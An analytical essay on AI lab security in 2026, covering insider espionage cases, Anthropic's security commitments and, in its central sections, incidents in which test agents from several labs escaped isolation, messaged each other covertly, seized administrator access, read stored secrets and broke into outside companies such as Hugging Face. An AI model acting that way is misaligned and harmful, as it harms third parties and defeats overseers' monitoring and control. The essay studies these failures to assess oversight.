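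They also reported hearing that a security official at one lab had told a colleague the lab wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its own had appeared in China. This is bad reasoning, since a spy has a motive to hide what he has stolen. But the story is third-hand, because an insider relayed the conversation to Edouard Harris, who relayed it to the newspaper's reporter.

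Edouard Harris went further and said that thieves were stealing American AI work "on a routine basis". The article offers no evidence, and his firm, Gladstone, which advises the government on AI risks, has some interest in those risks looking serious. The State Department said that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it takes security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. A source close to members of Congress who had visited DeepMind in 2023 thought its researchers paid more attention to security than academics did, though academics set a low standard for security.

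Staff at other labs have spoken more often about the dangers of the technology than about security. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind signed the 2024 letter. In November 2026, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic accused their managers of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter calling for slower development. These people plainly think their industry moves too fast, but they could still be satisfied with how their own labs protect model weights.

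OpenAI may feature so heavily in the testimony for several reasons. Its security may be worse than that of other labs. According to ifeng, OpenAI has had the most known cases of worrying behaviour by its models, which would give its staff more to complain about. It is also the most famous of the labs, so reporters have more reason to look for sources there. It has also had more public quarrels, and people who leave after a quarrel are more likely to talk to the press. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 after what he called a long disagreement with the leadership about the company's "core priorities" (Fortune, 2024).

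Silence from a lab's staff is therefore weak evidence that the lab is secure. According to CTech, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Kokotajlo blamed OpenAI's case on poor security and careless training, but said the other companies were not much better. He left OpenAI in 2024 and, as far as his public criticism shows, never worked at the others, so his comparison deserves less weight than his claims about OpenAI.

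### What anonymous sources can prove

Anonymous testimony can establish that somebody gave a warning, particularly when a reporter has seen it in writing, as with the emails about testing. The warnings to OpenAI's board are known from five people's accounts, which are good evidence if they spoke independently. But Reuters and *The New York Times* may have shared some sources, so the five people and the other two may not be seven separate witnesses.

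The testimony can't show how common the concerns were. If one in a hundred employees at a 4,000-person lab considered its security reckless, that would be 40 people, more than enough for a reporter to find five. A reporter might also find just five at a lab where half the staff felt that way, if most of them were afraid to talk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed during the disputes of 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that people still competed for jobs there, but employees can be content with a company without being confident in its security. An anonymous survey of a whole lab, asking how often people had seen a deadline override a security rule, would be much more informative than a few more interviews.

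It is harder still to tell whether acting on a warning would have prevented harm. Employees of a large company warn their managers about many things, most of which never happen. Reporters hear about the warnings that came before a disaster. A manager who ignored a hundred warnings, one of them correct, may have been careless or may have had no good way to tell which one. Radar Digital points out that the complaints Reuters collected do not show that the weaknesses caused any leak. The emails come closer to showing a causal link, because they were about monitoring models during tests and the July incident began in a test. Even so, better monitoring might only have helped OpenAI notice the problem sooner.

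## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the warnings before it

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives enough dates and decisions to trace how far each warning got within the company. But the report is OpenAI's own account, and the company had good reason to word it carefully because, according to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had already asked it to preserve evidence.

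### The warnings, date by date

Around 26 May, while OpenAI was training several research models, an internal team first saw agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) breaking restrictions. OpenAI had barred agents from using the internet or communicating with one another during many of the training tasks, but the team saw one exchanging messages with others and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whether it could have stopped the training, or whom it told. It would be more accurate to say that one team knew about the problem in late May, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company as a whole as knowing.

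On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network. The on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security weaknesses. They found that the agents were using an internal service to leave messages for one another and to move around the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop, and it continued. The responders seem to have missed that the agents had taken administrator control of that service the day before.

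OpenAI's word "advised" does not make clear who made the decision. The responders may have had the power to stop the test and chosen not to, or they may have been giving an opinion to the researchers who ran it. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. On 5 July responders opened a security incident, and this time they found the administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to the company that makes the software. They clearly had the authority to shut down a shared system. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July and has not said who approved the restart.

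The leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' messages or what they meant. OpenAI admitted this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report. Stuckey, the security chief, wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point".

Because of this, the leaders thought they were repairing a flaw in one service, and their fix was the right response to that. But the sightings in May and June had shown that agents kept looking for ways around the limits on them. Someone who knew that would have expected the agents to try again after the repair. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests restarted.

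The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

On 19 July, a further alert about OpenAI's own systems finally led to a full investigation. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

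Even after everyone with authority knew, stopping the models took time. OpenAI had shut down what it believed was all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, but found another copy running on 29 July. It has since been building a tool that lets responders halt every test of a given kind at once. Even a responder who wanted to stop everything on 27 June might not have had an easy way to do it.

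### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Time pressure may have played a part, but nothing OpenAI has published mentions a deadline. OpenAI's critics would expect this explanation because executives had replied by email that tests had to move quickly. The dates are consistent with it, since two days is not long to work out how an intruder took over a central service and what else it reached. But the emails concerned release dates, and OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. The staff may still have hurried out of habit, or because other research was waiting for the results.

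Divided ownership is a better-supported explanation. OpenAI wrote that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. A researcher who sees an agent cheating probably thinks of a faulty training task, which researchers fix all the time. A security engineer who sees the same agent's traffic probably looks for a vulnerability in the network. Each can do a reasonable job without telling the other. OpenAI's remedies also suggest that responsibilities were unclear, since they include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

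But a gap between research and security can't fully explain what happened. The people who learned about the messages on 27 June were responding to a security alert, yet eight days later the leaders in charge of security incidents did not know the messages existed. The information got lost within the security response, perhaps at a change of shift or because somebody had marked the first alert as dealt with.

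OpenAI also says the threat was new, calling the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Stuckey wrote that the investigators' theory on 5 July was "wildly different" from what the company knows now. Engineers who had only dealt with human intruders had little reason to suspect that separate test runs were working together, so their failure to predict what the agents would do next is excusable.

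It is a weaker excuse for letting the tests continue. The responders on 27 June already knew the strangest part, that models were behind the activity. An unexplained administrator account is a familiar sign of a break-in, whoever created it. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked WIRED why, if OpenAI had signs that agents were attacking the service, it wasn't monitoring the tests long before they reached Hugging Face. The company had a suitable tool, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the tool on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

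OpenAI's main defence is that the early signals are easier to recognise in hindsight. It wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post that they "should have". The defence deserves to be taken seriously, because alerts, like employees' warnings, are easier to dismiss when most of them come to nothing. A test of hacking skills produces suspicious traffic by design, and OpenAI has not published how many alerts its on-call staff handled that June.

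It is fairer to ask what a cautious person would have done with the information available at the time. On 27 June the decision was perhaps a close call. By 5 July the company had received a second, much more serious alert about the same service, just over a week after the first. Looking through the recent alerts would presumably have led the leaders to the first one and to the messages.

OpenAI's new rules also show that stopping the tests did not require foresight. Responders to the most severe kind of alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had established that the alert was real, so under the new rules they would have been expected to pause the tests if it had been classed as most severe.

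OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be right, but its researchers had by then used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so the comparison probably makes the monitoring look better than it is. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the test continued after the 27 June alert even though the person who received it roughly understood what was happening.

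Of the four explanations, confused ownership accounts for the most, particularly if it includes poor communication inside the security response. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) draws a similar conclusion in its title. Time pressure may have mattered as much, but the evidence would be in staff messages from between 5 and 7 July, which are not public.

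### What OpenAI has not disclosed

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity and described the test environment as "highly isolated", but did not mention the sightings in May and June or the incident of 5 July. It called the findings preliminary, and gave much more detail on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) noted that companies usually publish such details in a blog post or a report. On 26 August the alert of 27 June was still easy to overlook, because it appeared in the body of the technical report but not in its table of key events or the blog post.

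The largest gap in OpenAI's account is why the staff who knew had apparently not told Stuckey and the other executives responsible. When WIRED asked about this, a spokesperson repeated the comment about hindsight. OpenAI also hasn't explained why its monitoring took until 5 July to raise an alert about a service that had failed the day before. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the company left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. These would help show whether the researchers had told the agents what was off limits.

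Outsiders have not been able to check the most important decisions, those of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour only from 7 July, the day the tests restarted, to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company. More documents may come out as a result.

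The published account also left out some of the agents' activity elsewhere. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such cases on his blog, records that outside researchers found two more in September. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software, in May, and agents in training had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits to its sites, apparently starting on 12 May. The one team known to have noticed something in May therefore saw only a small part of what was happening.

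### Anthropic, Meta and a shared testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other labs to search their own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three break-ins by its Claude models. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

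The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that assesses models for several labs. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's did not have to defeat any barrier to get out. From April to July nobody looked where the problem would have been visible, but as far as Anthropic has disclosed, its staff, unlike OpenAI's, had not seen and set aside an earlier warning.

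The incidents would have been hard to find in the transcripts, because they occurred in only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after each round of tests, and a random sample of 10,000 of these runs would have had only about a one in three chance of including any of the six. Checking before the tests whether the machines could reach the internet would have been far easier, and Anthropic conceded that it should have done this more carefully.

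In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. It said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, and that a company-wide effort in the spring to strengthen security had missed tests run by outside firms. It maintained that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents. That is true of its own network, but a lab's security also includes choosing and checking contractors.

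Much less is known about Meta's case. The Information broke the story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. People who spoke to Mann said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed an incident on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In a 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester questioned how Meta authorises weaker safeguards during tests. The same question applies to every lab here, because they all switch off some protections to measure what a model can really do.

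On 4 August, OpenAI reported its own case involving Irregular. Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test by Irregular. Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Google said it had not disclosed the break-ins earlier because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

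| Case | Models reached outside systems | Company found out | Company told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google, with Irregular | May | By July | 18 September |

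Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures went back to a single test scenario, in which engineers had invented a company name that matched a real web address. Its usual background check had missed the match. This can't account for every incident, because Anthropic's three involved three different scenarios, but it explains why several labs reported such similar incidents within a week.

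Irregular also said that a lab typically wants thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours, shortly before a release. This is direct evidence of time pressure, though it comes from a contractor with an interest in pointing to it. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on how the tests were set up. People with only two or three days to finish are likely to skip that discussion.

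### One lab's culture or the industry's practice

The four Irregular cases share one cause, a contractor's bad setting, so they are weaker evidence about the industry than four independent failures would be. ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv company that investors valued at $450 million in 2025, so the labs had not picked an obscure supplier. But each lab could have checked whether the test machines had internet access, and none seems to have caught the problem in time. Even if the supplier made only one mistake, the four labs appear to have shared the practice of trusting it without checking.

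From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, the British government's AI Security Institute ran tests in which it deliberately gave models internet access. It found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts. The institute wasn't competing to launch a product, but it still underestimated what the models would do, so competition can't be the only reason that testers make this mistake.

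Some of them have a considered reason for the risk. Irregular argues that tests without internet access can be less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes specialists debating whether to connect test environments to the internet, after technology firms kept them isolated for a generation. Testers who deliberately open a connection and monitor it have made a decision that others can challenge, but the labs in the Irregular cases did not know the connection was open.

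So weak containment and thin monitoring of tests seem to be common practice in the industry. OpenAI is the only lab whose staff are on record as seeing a warning and carrying on, but that is partly because it has published the most about what its staff saw. Anthropic has said that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning about a faulty task as a false positive. This resembles OpenAI's decision of 27 June, though the consequences were far smaller.

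Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it became suspicious, but this does not show that its security culture was better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had shown the industry two days earlier what such a suspicion could mean, while its own responders had to decide what to do before anyone had seen a case like it. A proper comparison would require knowing what staff at each lab did with ambiguous alerts before 21 July, and only OpenAI has published any part of that record.

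## Espionage and insider theft cases

People were stealing AI companies' secrets before models began breaking out of tests. Three engineers, one each at Google, xAI and OpenAI, have faced court cases over alleged theft, but only the Google engineer is known to have been convicted. In 2023, an outsider stole details from an OpenAI discussion forum.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. His job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the federal indictment, he began copying such documents to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Prosecutors say he copied more than 2,000 pages.

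Google monitored transfers out of its network. Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDF files. A few weeks after he started uploading files, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google.

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files during a stay in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned later that month, and three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. Its staff searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed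 for 19 months. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

The defence argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the jury evidently thought Google had done so. A lab that lets all its employees read everything may still weaken its case against a thief.

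### Xuechen Li at xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li had joined in early 2024 and helped train Grok, the company's model, so he had a legitimate reason to see confidential work. According to xAI's complaint, he sold about $7 million of company shares in July 2025 and copied confidential files to a personal system on the day he received the last of the money. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleges that he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying.

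xAI says it discovered this on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, much faster than at Google, but Li had already been gone for two weeks. xAI also says that he admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, to taking files.

In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order limits possible damage while a case proceeds, and doesn't decide whether anyone stole anything. The claims against Li are civil, so he could have to pay money but can't go to prison over them. xAI separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get secrets. Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not described wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI file an amended version.

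### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. They concluded someone had installed it about two days earlier. Leaders often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

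Alfozan had no authority to use the room, but security cameras had recorded him near it on several earlier dates. According to the complaint, as reported in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), he went into the room on 5 October, after OpenAI had found the recorder, and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly found his bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder inside.

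Much of the evidence consists of questions he allegedly typed into AI systems. Before the recorder appeared, he used an internal productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, its calendars and where its leaders worked. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an AI tool for employees to look for documents on executives' trips to Saudi Arabia and to find out who from the company would probably be meeting the country's ministers. Investigators also say he used his wife's chatbot account for help building a recorder.

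Other employees had complained that OpenAI's monorepo exposed too much to too many people, and the internal tool raises a similar problem. Without it, an engineer who wanted to know an executive's movements would have had to search through many documents or ask colleagues, who might have wondered why he was interested. The tool saves that work for honest staff and spies alike. It also records every question, which helped investigators afterwards. The record would have been more useful to OpenAI if someone had reviewed it before the recorder was installed.

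Prosecutors and the defence disagree about what Alfozan intended. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes the prosecutors' case for keeping him in jail. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. According to them, he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the United States.

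His lawyers said he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month. This is a reasonable explanation for the tickets, but it does not explain the recorder.

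The charge is much narrower than the story about Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. According to a defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for either theory. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete.

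On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier ordered Alfozan held, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. The court was due to hear that request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

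OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI. In October it said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Both statements could be true if the files contained, for example, research plans or business strategies, which OpenAI's statement did not cover.

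OpenAI may also have changed who can enter which rooms. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, but it is unclear whether the company did this before September. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

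### The intrusion OpenAI kept private

The hacker who stole details from OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023 was apparently an outsider. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the hacker got in. The forum gave the hacker access to information from many researchers at once.

*The New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024, more than a year later. According to its report, executives decided not to make the intrusion public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

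Laws on data breaches mostly protect personal information, so a company can lose valuable research without having to tell anyone. The executives' belief that the hacker was a private individual may have been well founded, but it was a risky reason not to tell the FBI. A foreign agency would want to look like a private individual, and the FBI has more ways to tell the difference than an AI company does.

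### Applicants under false identities

Spies can also apply for jobs at AI labs. Anthropic discussed this risk in the documents it had to publish before selling shares to the public, beginning with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In the filing, as quoted by Constantin, Anthropic said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that competitors and groups backed by foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

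Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened, and the pressure on staff only as a possibility. A warning about what might happen is often weak evidence in such filings, because companies list many possible problems there, partly to protect themselves if investors sue later. The quoted passage doesn't show how many people applied under false names, who sent them or whether Anthropic hired any.

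In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training firm, hired a software engineer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. He turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The company found out when his new work computer began loading malicious software. An impostor who did his job well and read only what his colleagues could read would have been much harder to catch.

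Checks before hiring can't protect a lab from pressure on an honest employee, who might have large debts or relatives in another country. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff, controls their access and monitors for insider risk. It has also recruited people from American intelligence to do some of this work.

### Broad access, physical security and slow detection

| Case | Access the person had | How the company found out | Time until discovery | Legal position |
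|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Documents related to his work | Search of his past activity after he resigned | 19 months from the first upload | Convicted |
| Li, xAI | Files on the model he helped train | Routine review of logs | 17 days | Alleged in a civil suit |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | An engineer's ordinary access, but no authority to use the room | Staff found the recorder | About two days | Charged |
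| OpenAI forum, 2023 | None, apparently | Not public | Not public | No known charge |

Slow detection did the most damage in Ding's case. Google always had the records that eventually exposed him, but nobody searched them thoroughly until he had left. Narrower access might have reduced what he could take, but he would still have needed many of the documents for his job. The same applies to Li, if xAI's account is correct.

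Alfozan's case was mainly about physical security. A rule kept him out of the meetings, but if the charge is true, nothing stopped him from reaching the television. Broad access to internal information allegedly helped him plan. Restricting access to the monorepo or locking up the weights would not have prevented this, because the recorder was there to capture what people said. The forum is the clearest example of broad access causing a loss, because ideas are easier to steal when researchers share them freely in one place.

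All three engineers had a reason to think about leaving their employer. Ding was running another company, Li had accepted a job elsewhere, and Alfozan was allegedly discussing when he would leave. A lab could watch the activity of departing staff more closely and block uploads from work laptops to personal accounts. These measures would take up far less of researchers' time than compartmentalisation. But staff don't always announce their plans, and Google would have had to review Ding's activity while he still appeared to be an ordinary employee.

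### Why the cases give no rate of theft

The number of known thefts depends on how many happen, what share the companies notice and what share of those become public. Suppose the public knows of four thefts. If companies notice half of all thefts and half of those become public, there have been 16, but if both shares are a tenth, there have been 400. Nobody knows either share, and the true figures could lie well outside this range.

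The known cases are also a biased sample, because more careful people are less likely to be caught. Ding uploaded more files from China after Google had noticed nothing for months, and Alfozan allegedly left his identity card in a bag with a recorder. None of the four cases involved a confirmed theft of weights, but a lab might never discover such a theft.

Companies then choose which known cases to disclose. A trial can expose the secrets the company wants to protect, and news of a theft may alarm investors. xAI had more reason than most to go public, because it wanted to stop an engineer from taking its methods to a rival. An announcement by OpenAI in 2023 would have embarrassed the company without recovering anything, so it had less reason to disclose.

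Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it now has less freedom to keep security incidents private. US rules generally require listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. But the company itself decides whether an incident is material, and it can't report incidents it hasn't detected.

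A rise in prosecutions would not prove that theft was becoming more common. When he announced Alfozan's arrest, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American work on superintelligence one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. More agents working on such cases should find more of them even if the number of thefts stays the same.

A lab could estimate how much insider theft it misses by asking trusted employees to copy harmless marked files in various ways and counting how often the security team notices. If the team caught only three attempts out of ten, the lab would have good reason to distrust its record of no detected thefts.

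## Security commitments and security assessments

Outsiders can judge a lab's security by its written commitments and by how informed people rate its defences, since its record of detected thefts is a poor guide. Anthropic's commitments are worth following closely because it has published each version and explained the changes.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each of which includes measures against misuse and theft. Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, whose security measures defended against opportunistic thieves.

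Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. ASL-3 should make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", according to a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that criticises AI companies' safety plans. The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

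Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation (a second person's approval) for access to weights and an early form of egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave). Anthropic called the step a precaution, because it had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3. But its policy required the higher standard until it could show that a model was well below the danger threshold, so it had to meet ASL-3 or hold the model back for more testing.

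### The insider exception

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers the standard covers. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working secretly for a foreign government. The new one excluded all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state was involved. The term includes anyone who can request access to the systems that process model weights, regardless of skill.

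Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One danger behind ASL-3 was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that this danger arises when many people can use a model without its safeguards, and that users are more likely to get around the safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. It adds that employees hardly affect this risk because few of them could steal a model. The other danger was that models might sabotage AI research from within, which doesn't depend on theft.

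The point about few employees is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who copied the weights and posted them online would give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic must have thought this very unlikely, but the changelog contains no estimate.

AI Lab Watch objected that many attackers can hack an insider. An outsider who takes over the right employee's account has that employee's access, so a lab that can't stop its own staff may also fail to stop the criminals ASL-3 does cover. The newsletter inferred that Anthropic had added the exception at the last minute because it had to meet the standard and couldn't do so under the old wording.

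The timing supports that inference. Anthropic had rewritten the standard in October 2024, partly to clarify which attackers it covered, and had revised the policy again in March 2025. Its argument about insiders would have been just as good either time, but it changed the footnote only when the standard was about to apply. This isn't proof, because a deadline also makes people read their own rules closely, and somebody at Anthropic may have noticed only then that the footnote required more than the danger justified.

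In an online exchange with another critic, an Anthropic employee said that, as far as they knew, the company was broadly keeping to the letter and spirit of ASL-3. The employee also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident. This is reassuring about the company's response to a theft, but people read a standard's scope to learn which thefts the company expects to prevent.

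The two also disagreed about employees of Anthropic's partners, such as the companies whose data centres run its models. The critic feared that the exception covered hundreds of people outside Anthropic, or perhaps only tens, including executives with commercial reasons to want the weights. The employee thought the standard still protected against partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, but did not know every detail of Anthropic's vetting of its partners. The risk depends heavily on how many outsiders have authorised access, and neither gave a firm number.

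Anthropic had considered the threat from insiders. Its policy page still lists the controls it planned in October 2024, including clearance levels for staff, fake model weights as traps and sweeps of its offices for listening devices (Anthropic, 2026). When it activated ASL-3, it promised further work on sophisticated insiders. The amended footnote narrowed Anthropic's claim about whom it could stop, but the company may not have dropped any controls.

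### Version 3 of the policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other labs did. The next security standard, ASL-4, was meant to protect model weights from states, although Anthropic had not yet specified how. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and includes protection against states only among the recommendations.

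| What a model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for every lab |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
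| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work that AI searches for threats, including worrying behaviour by insiders | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the measures in the right-hand column, because the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections and Anthropic does not. These conditions follow the economic argument that a costly control is easier to accept when rivals bear the cost too.

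The top row is odd because a model with that ability needed ASL-3 in 2025, but Anthropic now suggests that the industry needs roughly the protection against theft that ASL-2 provided. Anthropic holds itself to a higher standard in that row than it suggests for the industry, but its own standard is the lower one in the other two rows.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the policy's references to SL4 and insiders, and read it as requiring Anthropic to protect against insider threats. Anthropic's plan to search its logs for worrying behaviour is a much weaker promise, because it might catch a dishonest employee only after a theft.

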